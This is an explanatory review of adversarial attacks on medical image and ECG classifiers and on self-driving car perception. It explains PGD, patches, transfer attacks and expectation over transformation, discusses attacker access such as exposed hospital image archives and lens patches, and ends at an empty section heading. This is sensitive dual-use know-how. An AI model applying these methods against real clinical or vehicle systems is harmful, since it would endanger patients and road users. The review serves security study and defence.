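# Adversarial attacks on medical AI and self-driving cars: the danger to society and the case for studying attacks

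## Adversarial examples and the medical and driving systems in use

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, such as an X-ray with faint changes to its pixels or a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trace the technique back to junk email, whose senders added harmless words or changed spellings to get past spam filters. Around 2014, researchers found the same weakness in deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) that recognise images, and the changes that fooled them could be too small for a person to see.

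Researchers who study adversarial attacks usually claim that they endanger safety-critical systems already in use, especially those that read medical images or steer cars. Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine may be unusually vulnerable, and that an attacker could manipulate a clinical system even where a doctor still checks its output. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, make the broader point that machine learning is now central to health care, defence and finance.

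The other claim is that studying attacks helps defenders more than attackers. Finlayson and colleagues make a mild version of this claim when they hope their results will lead more researchers to look for defences. Supporting the full claim requires evidence of both what defenders have gained from published attacks and what attackers have gained that they would otherwise have lacked.

### How an attack finds its changes

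A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (or three per pixel in a colour image), and computes a probability for each category, such as "collapsed lung" or "no finding". Its parameters, of which a modern network has millions, determine how it weighs one pixel against another.

Developers set the parameters by training the model on images whose correct labels they know. They measure its error with a loss function, which is small when the model is right and confident and large when it is wrong. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

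The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. During training, developers compute the gradient with respect to the parameters and move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation but keeps the parameters fixed and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers call the difference between the original image and the altered one the perturbation.

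Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used way to find a damaging perturbation. The attacker starts from the original image, x(0), and repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + a · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- x(t) is the image after t steps, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters.
- L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels.
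- "sign" discards the size of each slope and keeps its direction: +1 for a pixel where more brightness would raise the loss, −1 for a pixel where less would.
- a is the step size, the amount by which each pixel moves in one step.
- Proj is the projection. It takes any pixel that has moved more than a fixed amount e from its original value and puts it back at the nearest permitted value.

Suppose e is 0.02, a is 0.005, and a pixel starts at 0.500 with a slope that is always positive. After four steps the pixel reaches 0.520, and the projection holds it there however long the attack runs. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps and an e of 0.02 in experiments on medical classifiers. The word "descent" in the name can be confusing because the attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending on the loss with its sign reversed. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can instead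 replace y with that answer and lower the loss.

Researchers use the bound e to approximate "too small to notice". It makes experiments comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within it if a larger change would also go unnoticed.

A linear model shows how such small changes can add up. Let the model compute a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding the products. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, so that each change pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

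10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

A change of 0.01 in a pixel isn't visible, because it is only about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. But the resulting shift in the model's score can change the diagnosis. If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a move from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the probability of disease from 38% to 62%.

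Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by chance, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. A model can therefore perform well on grainy images and still fail against a deliberate perturbation. At the same weights, the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

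The sum above does not describe deep networks exactly, because they are not linear. But many consist largely of pieces that behave linearly over short distances, and Finlayson and colleagues report that researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to those pieces.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether an attack matters outside the laboratory depends on its threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Any error would satisfy some attackers, but insurance fraud requires a specific one, such as a diagnosis that justifies a costly procedure.

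In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can send the model many inputs and learn from its outputs. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, building adversarial examples against it, and submitting them to the real target. Transfer attacks often work because separately trained models tend to share weaknesses.

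The attacker in a "black-box" attack may still know a good deal about the target. In the transfer attacks of Finlayson and colleagues, the substitute and the target had the same architecture (arrangement of layers) and differed only in their training. An outsider may have to guess the architecture of a commercial product, but Finlayson and colleagues think this would be easy in medicine, since nearly all the successful published systems adapted one of a handful of standard networks.

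Changing the model's input is often the hardest part of an attack. A digital attack alters the image file, so the attacker must reach the file between the camera or scanner and the model. A physical attack changes the scene or the light reaching the sensor. It needs no access to a computer, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change, which is difficult on a road. Hospitals take medical images with set positions and exposures, so, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, conditions vary less and an attack need not tolerate as much change.

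The adversarial patch suits physical attacks. It is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that causes errors wherever it appears in the image. Within its area the attacker may change the pixels as much as they like. To design a patch p, the attacker maximises

E[ log P( target | A(p, x, l, r) ) ]

Here A pastes the patch into image x at location l with rotation and scaling r, P is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen category, and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. Because of this averaging, the attacker can design the patch once and reuse it on images they have not seen. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who fixes such a patch to a camera lens so that a screening system finds disease in every patient. A record of the original file would not expose the fraud, because the patch is already in the picture when the camera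 takes it.

All these attacks work through the ordinary input of a trained model, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data.

### Medical devices that advise and devices that decide

How much harm an error can do depends heavily on whether a system advises a person or acts alone. *The Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Echocardiographic Detection of Congenital Heart Defects in the Fetus*, a review of heart-ultrasound software, reports a scale from the American Society of Echocardiography that makes this distinction. "Assisted" products supply data, and "augmentative" products analyse the data into a clinically meaningful measure. Both leave the decision to a physician, while "autonomous" products decide without one.

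The best public record of medical AI in use is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices authorised for sale. It held 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), an analysis of FDA data by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By date of decision, the FDA authorised 42 of them in the two decades to 2015, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. It added 181 more in the first half of 2026, three quarters of them in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total and reports that, as of September, none of the devices used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

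The total is only a rough guide to the number of products. The FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses devices whose summaries lack them. Its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* also leaves out authorised devices until the agency has published their summaries. New versions of one product can appear as separate entries, which inflates the total. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, merged these repeats in the January 2026 list, reducing 1,357 entries to 1,063 products.

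Rowe and colleagues also sorted the entries by function. Software that interprets images or signals made up 57.5%, including tools that produce a clearer scan and tools that find disease in it. Another 28.0% supported clinical decisions with risk scores, alerts or predictions, for instance by notifying a radiologist of an urgent case. These categories describe what a device computes, not who makes the final decision, but the typical product supplies information to a clinician.

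The clearest exceptions screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. Finlayson and colleagues date the first US authorisation of an image-reading algorithm that diagnoses without a clinician's input to April 2018. By May 2026 FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database recorded five clearances for retinopathy-detection software, shared among three makers: AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk. The database itself does not label the devices autonomous. For that one has to look at each product:

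- IntuitionLabs describes LumineticsCore, from Digital Diagnostics, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.
- Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that Eyenuk's EyeArt identifies the disease without a physician's help.
- The FDA cleared AEYE Health's AEYE-DS to detect more than mild retinopathy automatically, and Healio (2024), relaying a company release, calls it fully autonomous.

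The count of three makers is a minimum because other kinds of device may also decide alone, but it is small compared with the 1,614 entries. For most authorised medical AI, a clinician can therefore still question the output even if an attacker deceives the model. In retinopathy screening, a false "no disease" result could leave a patient without a referral to a specialist.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's discussion paper considers grading these devices by their autonomy and by the harm a wrong output could do. They range from a health risk score to software that prescribes medication by itself.

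Authorisation is also weak evidence of how a device affects care. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Without such studies, it is hard to estimate how often a device's output, right or wrong, changes what happens to a patient.

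### Cars with and without a driver

Driver assistance systems keep a car in its lane, hold its distance from the car ahead or brake in an emergency, while the driver remains responsible. They are common on new cars, and far more vehicles have them than drive themselves. Because these systems act directly on the vehicle, a driver may learn of an error only after the car has braked or steered, and then has seconds or less to correct it. A radiologist, by contrast, sees a model's output before anyone treats the patient.

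Driverless taxis remove that check. The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had about 4,000 vehicles in autumn 2026 and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which relays reporting by InsideEVs and Semafor. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that in September Waymo served 15 cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

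Waymo's own safety figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These figures give a baseline for the cars' safety in ordinary traffic, but they do not measure how the cars would respond to a scene arranged to deceive them.

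The cars also mishandle some ordinary scenes. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of its cars entered a construction zone and, a day later, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

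Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi service, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, an account of Baidu's third-quarter results, that the service had reached 30 cities and driven more than 390 million kilometres in automated mode by the end of October. Baidu's total covers automated driving in general, without separating out the distance driven with nobody at the wheel, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres).

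Waymo employs remote human operators who help its driverless cars when they run into difficulty, according to UA.News. But an operator can help only once the car or someone else has detected a problem, and a successful adversarial example may make the car misread the road without any sign of an error.

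## Attacks on medical image classifiers

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues attacked deep learning models that detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each task, they took ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet, and trained it further on public medical images. Pretraining lets a network learn general visual features first.

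Each model chose between two answers, such as "melanoma" and "benign". The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly, with e = 0.02 for the PGD attacks.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
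| White-box adversarial patch | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box adversarial patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

An accuracy of 0% means the attack made every answer wrong, whereas guessing between two equally common answers would be right about half the time. Under white-box PGD, the models gave these wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. Finlayson and colleagues describe the PGD changes as imperceptible, but this was their own impression, and they did not test it with doctors.

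The ordinary patch was a control. The researchers made it from the image that the model classified most confidently as the attacker's chosen category, and pasted it into the test images in place of the adversarial patch. If it had caused as many errors, the adversarial patch might have worked only by covering part of the image.

On X-rays, the ordinary patch did more harm than the 92.1% accuracy suggests. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. The ordinary patch cut the X-ray model's AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, so the model could barely tell diseased lungs from healthy ones. Accuracy can stay high despite such a failure when most test images belong to one category. The adversarial patches pushed the AUC down to 0.004 or less, so the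 model ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

Finlayson and colleagues built these models to resemble published systems, and no hospital used them. Their black-box attacker had advantages a real outsider might lack, because the substitute model shared the target's architecture, pretraining and source of medical images.

### Whether medical images are easier targets

Finlayson and colleagues expect medicine to be an easy target not only because images are standardised and a few networks are reused, but also because even specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. An attacker could alter only borderline scans, and an expert who reviewed them later would struggle to show that the model's answer was wrong. A model's output is also likely to be most useful for these scans.

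Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how small a successful perturbation could be, using white-box attacks on ResNet-50 models for the same three kinds of image. With a bound of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal images and X-rays and to 0.43% on skin images. They note that attacks on everyday photographs often need a bound above 8/255, and conclude that medical images are much easier to attack.

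That comparison is weaker than it looks because the figure for everyday photographs comes from another paper and describes targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer. Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, which is easier. Their two-category X-ray model was also poor before the attack, with an accuracy of 94% but an AUC of only 0.61, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a good X-ray model would respond.

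"Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems" offers two explanations for the vulnerability of medical image classifiers. Biological textures can make a model sensitive to large areas of an image, including areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The network may also be larger than a medical task needs, because it was designed for the variety of everyday photographs. In plots of the loss around individual images, the loss rose much more steeply for medical images than for everyday ones, so a small change to a medical image was enough to cause an error.

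Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the outputs of a late layer of the network. These detectors separated attacked from normal images with an AUC above 0.98 for every attack and dataset, and a detector trained on one kind of attack recognised the others. This is probably because the perturbations spread over the whole image and drew the network's attention away from the lesion (the diseased area) to irrelevant regions.

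But these tests used four standard attacks that weren't designed to evade a detector. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack concentrated on diseased regions might be harder to detect. Li, Huang and colleagues built such an attack in *LatAtk* (2025). Their method uses a separate network to outline the lesion, changes pixels only inside that outline, and penalises changes that disturb the image's texture. They report that it transfers better and is better concealed than earlier attacks. Preserving texture helps an image look unaltered to a person, but doesn't by itself ensure that the image would evade a detector that uses the network's internal features.

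### How much an outsider needs to know

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied what makes transfer attacks work. They consider these attacks more realistic than white-box attacks. They trained many pairs of target and substitute models on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of lymph-node tissue that might contain breast cancer. They varied the models' architecture, pretraining and training images, and attacked with both PGD and its one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

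The bound was 0.02 for pixel values from −1 to 1, the largest at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over the two attack methods and two architectures. A lower AUC means a more successful attack.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
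| Pretrained substitute, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained substitute, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Substitute without pretraining, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **Target without pretraining, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Substitute without pretraining, same architecture and images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
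| Different architecture, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

In the retinal task, a transfer attack did as much damage as a white-box one when both models were pretrained. When only the target was pretrained, the same attack left its AUC at 0.80. The pattern was weaker for X-rays and reversed for lymph nodes, where attacks transferred better between models without pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining had also helped the models a lot on retinas, less on X-rays and not at all on lymph nodes. They suggest that where pretraining helps, both models keep more of what they learned from ImageNet and so draw similar boundaries between categories.

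The attack was also weaker when the substitute and target models were trained on different images, even though both sets were random halves of one collection. An outsider who gathered images from other hospitals and scanners would probably do worse still. But keeping training data private did not reliably protect a model. A pretrained retinal model trained on a small private set of about 3,900 images had an AUC of 0.88. This fell to 0.13 under attack from a pretrained substitute that had the same architecture but had seen none of those images.

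These results qualify the 2018 black-box figures but don't overturn them. Finlayson and colleagues tested the combination that most favours the attacker, but developers often chose the same one because pretrained standard networks work well.

Bortsova and colleagues also report that black-box perturbations became visible before they did the most damage, and infer that medical systems may not be very easy to attack this way. But the experiment behind this inference used only models without pretraining, whereas the pretrained retinal models failed completely at a perturbation limit that the researchers themselves judged subtle. They also judged visibility by comparing the original and altered images side by side, while a clinician would normally see only the altered one. They recommend a blinded study with medical experts to settle the question.

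Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to rely less on standard networks, pretraining and public data, and to withhold details of a system's design while still publishing how they evaluated it. Without pretraining, however, the retinal model's AUC on unaltered images fell from 0.94 to 0.86, so patients would receive worse readings every day for protection against an attack that might never happen. The researchers therefore recommend this change only where it does not significantly reduce performance.

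### Heart tracings

Adversarial attacks also work on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a line. Software increasingly reads the short ECGs that watches and wearable monitors produce. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu et al., 2019) attacked a 13-layer network whose design had won a 2017 competition for classifying such tracings. The network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise with 88% accuracy.

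Ordinary PGD worked badly here for an unusual reason. It moves neighbouring points up or down by fixed amounts, which leaves square steps in the line that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues therefore built the smoothing into the attack:

x_adv = x + (1/m) · Σ (θ ∗ K_i)

Here x is the original tracing and θ is a raw perturbation. Each K_i is a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∗ replaces every point of θ with an average of the points around it, weighted by K_i. The formula averages the results for m bells of different widths. The attacker uses PGD to adjust θ so that the tracing fools the network after smoothing, because smoothing a finished perturbation might remove the details that made it work.

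This white-box attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the tracings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings, and on average judged that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same class of rhythm. The smooth changes were hard to spot, even though the specialists knew that one tracing in each pair was altered. They picked out the altered tracing 62% of the time when the changes were smooth, compared with 95% for ordinary PGD and the 50% expected from guessing.

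The network still misread the altered tracings after further small changes. Han and colleagues added random noise to one of them 1,000 times, smoothing it each time, and the network misread all 1,000 versions.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Medical image models have changed since these experiments. The convolutional networks of 2018 scan an image with small filters. Many developers now use vision transformers instead, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. Some also compress their models to run on phones and portable instruments.

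*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested both developments on images of blood cells that might contain malaria parasites. The researchers' main model was Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, which they compressed by storing many of its parameters as 8-bit integers. The compressed model classified about 98% of unaltered images correctly.

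A one-step attack left the compressed model with 68% accuracy and the uncompressed one with 15%, which suggested that rounding the numbers gave some protection. But twenty steps of white-box PGD with e = 0.03 reduced the compressed model's accuracy to 0%, which shows that a weak test attack can make a model look safe. The PGD attack also reduced the accuracy of a second transformer and MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, to 0%. In the procedure Hasan and colleagues describe, the attacker computes the changes on the uncompressed model, so someone with only that version could still defeat the compressed copy.

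Transfer was much less successful. Hasan and colleagues built perturbations on MobileNetV3 and tested them on Swin-Tiny, which still classified 81% of the images correctly when compressed and 82% when not. They had raised e to 0.1 for this test, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps and far beyond the usual bounds. The result is consistent with Bortsova and colleagues' finding that a mismatch between substitute and target can protect the target, though Hasan and colleagues tried only one substitute. An attacker who guessed that the target was a transformer could train a transformer as the substitute.

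Other recent systems combine an image with text. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) trained models to label a patient's chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using a public collection of 3,999 cases with written reports. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 100.

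PGD with e = 0.03 reduced the image model to an F1 score of 0 when it worked alone. The effect on combined models depended on how the researchers joined the two parts:

- A model that merged image and text features before classifying them fell only from 94.94 to 90.54.
- A model with a trained final layer that weighed the two separate predictions fell from 93.73 to 92.25.
- A model that simply added the two predictions fell from 91.88 to 14.65.

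Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining sources of information makes models more robust, but the text in their experiment included the radiologist's findings and impression, which often reveal the answer. The model with the trained final layer seems to have relied mostly on that text. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms and left the images unchanged, its score dropped to 33.04, close to the 37.32 that the text model scored by itself. A system meant to read an X-ray before a radiologist does would have no such report.

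White-box PGD remains as effective against these newer image models as it was in 2018, while the success of transfer attacks still varies widely. Both teams, like the earlier ones, attacked models they had trained themselves, so their results do not give a failure rate for any FDA-authorised product.

### Where the attacker has to stand

A scan passes from the scanner to a hospital's image archive or directly to the software that analyses it. To use PGD, an attacker must intercept the file, compute a perturbation for that image and put the altered file back before the model reads it. Bortsova and colleagues distinguish insiders, who already work in the health system and might do this for financial gain, from outsiders, who must first break in.

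Attacks are easier for insiders, especially those whose job is to send images to someone else's model. A clinic that had to submit skin photographs to an insurer's software could alter any file before submitting it. Even without control of the model, the clinic might see enough of its outputs to learn which changes work.

Weak hospital security can help outside attackers. According to Bortsova and colleagues, the DICOM standard, which governs how hospitals store and exchange medical images, dates from before cybersecurity was a concern and leaves serious gaps. They also cite a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel, which found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries. An attacker could copy images from an exposed archive and use them to help train a substitute model. To alter a patient's scan, the attacker would also need permission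 to change files and access to the scan before it reaches the model. Such security gaps can last because hospital software is slow and costly to update. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most hospitals in 2013 still used a system of disease codes published in 1978.

Someone who can replace a file may have easier options than an adversarial example, such as swapping in another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues argue that software could detect a swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones or searching for repeats, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An adversarial example passes both checks because it is still the right patient's scan. The attacker could also paint a tumour into the image or remove one. In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues thought this less likely because realistic edits were hard to make and needed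 large training sets, but image generators have improved greatly since.

An attacker who can change the model's reported diagnosis directly has even less need for adversarial examples. They are therefore most useful to someone who controls the image but not the model or its report, such as the clinic in the insurance example.

White-box attackers also need the model's parameters, which a hospital or vendor can keep on its own servers. But if the model runs on a phone or a portable microscope, the parameters are stored on the device, and anyone who has the device may be able to extract them.

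An attacker needs only a few moments with a camera to fix an adversarial patch to its lens, but there is less evidence that this attack works. Finlayson and colleagues added their patches to digital files, so their results do not measure how well a printed patch would work after a real lens had blurred it and changed its colours. Hasan and colleagues also note that they did not test patterns placed directly on a blood smear.

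## Attacks on the cameras and other sensors of cars

A car's camera photographs a road sign many times as the car approaches, so a pattern on the sign has to mislead the model for much of the way.

Cars have other sensors besides cameras. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of the field, lists radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The survey distinguishes attacks on a system's data, its model and its input. The physical attacks below change the input, either by altering something in the scene or by interfering with what a sensor receives.

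### The argument that a moving car is hard to fool

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that the danger is small because a car's view of a sign changes as it moves. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances corresponded to several metres on a road.

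Lu and colleagues tested YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the photographs. A detector finds and labels each object in a scene, whereas a classifier only labels the image it receives. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterative attack similar to PGD. At 1.5 metres the rates were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that the fine details of the perturbation disappear with distance.

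The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance. A one-step attack that the researchers designed against a separate classifier produced a coarser pattern, which worked better from further away. It cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

The researchers also fixed a webcam to the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and drove towards printed signs attached to a real sign. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames and correctly in the rest. A car could ignore such brief errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. The experiment tested only a research detector, not the car's own systems.

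But the attacks in these experiments were not designed for a moving camera. The researchers computed each perturbation for one photograph, without optimizing it to work from other distances. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this was possible. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), simulates many views of an object and searches for the alteration that works best on average. The attacker chooses the altered version x′ that maximises

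E[ log P( target | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

As in the formula for the adversarial patch, P is the probability of the attacker's chosen category and E is an average over random changes. The other symbols mean the following:

- x is the original image, or the colouring of an object's surface.
- t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change in brightness.
- d measures how different the altered and original versions look in that view, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping that difference small.

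The attacker cannot calculate this average over every possible view, so each step uses a random sample of views. The attacker computes the gradient for each view in the sample and changes the pixels in the direction that improves the average. For a solid object, the simulated views also include the object's shape and the camera's perspective.

The logarithm penalises a pattern heavily if it fails completely in some views. Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at four others, while another gives it 0.60 at all five. The average logarithm is about −3.7 for the first and −0.5 for the second. If the two are equally conspicuous, the attacker prefers the second, even though the first is almost certain to succeed at its best distance.

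Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard classifier of everyday images. They altered 1,000 images and applied 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the model assigned the attacker's chosen category 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with colouring designed to make the model label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the model labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be mistaken for an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs.

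These results show that a change of view does not by itself defeat an attack. But an attack that works from a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation, which people may notice more easily. The experiments tested a classifier on small objects and did not include a detector or a car.

### Road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same principle to full-size road signs. They combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. They used a mask to keep the perturbation on the sign, because an attacker cannot control the background, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

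The team built two classifiers, one trained on US signs and one on German signs with US stop signs added. They used white-box attacks to try to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The table shows how often the classifier gave that exact label.

| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
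| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure for a stationary camera comes from only 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the driving tests, the researchers mounted a phone in a car, approached the sign on a straight track at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Some of the successes were also narrow. From five feet away at a 45-degree angle, the US classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

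The greater weakness is that the researchers cropped each frame to the sign by hand before running the classifier. When they used partly random crops instead, the share of images classified as the chosen speed limit fell to an average of 70% for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. But most of the other outputs were still wrong, and the German classifier never output "stop".

In October 2017 the Illinois group challenged what these results meant for cars. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers argued that cropping and resizing had removed much of the variation in distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is rarely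 exact, so the pattern's position within it changes from frame to frame. They stressed that detectors might still be vulnerable, but that nobody had yet shown it.

Two months later, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), themselves fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They also made physical objects that worked, although the attacks needed large perturbations. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that made YOLO v2 miss a stop sign in more than 85% of the frames of a laboratory video.

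A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object. The 2018 paper also reported early results for an appearing attack, in which stickers made a model detect an object that was not there.

These experiments countered the claim that detectors were safe, but combining frames still provides protection. Ma, Wang and colleagues explain that a driving system's tracker, which follows objects over time, needs consistent detections across several frames before a change affects driving, so an error in a single frame may have no effect.

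*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage for a vehicle, designed to make a self-driving car's tracker shift its estimate of the vehicle's position as the viewing angle changes. In one case the error grew from 0.31 to 0.63 and then 0.91 metres, so the vehicle seemed to be moving into the self-driving car's path, and the driving software braked hard. Checking for consistency between frames would not necessarily expose the errors, because they formed a plausible movement. The researchers tested the attack on public datasets, not on a real car.

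None of these experiments tested sign recognition in a commercial car, which other researchers have examined separately.

### Light on a sign

An attacker can also use light to change a sign's appearance, sometimes without attaching anything to it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment by Hsiao and colleagues in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80. Another group designed patches that look unremarkable by day but make the model misread the sign at night, when they reflect a car's headlights. These methods can be hard to notice, but each depends on particular lighting.

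*Invisible Reflections* (2024) used an infrared laser, whose light people can't see but some cameras can. The researchers tested the attack on four cameras without infrared filters and two sign-recognition models. A suitable filter would block the laser's light. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of indoor tests with everything stationary and at least 80.5% of outdoor tests with a moving vehicle. The researchers also devised a check, based on the physical properties of the reflections, that detected 96% of the attacks.

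### Lane markings and the road surface

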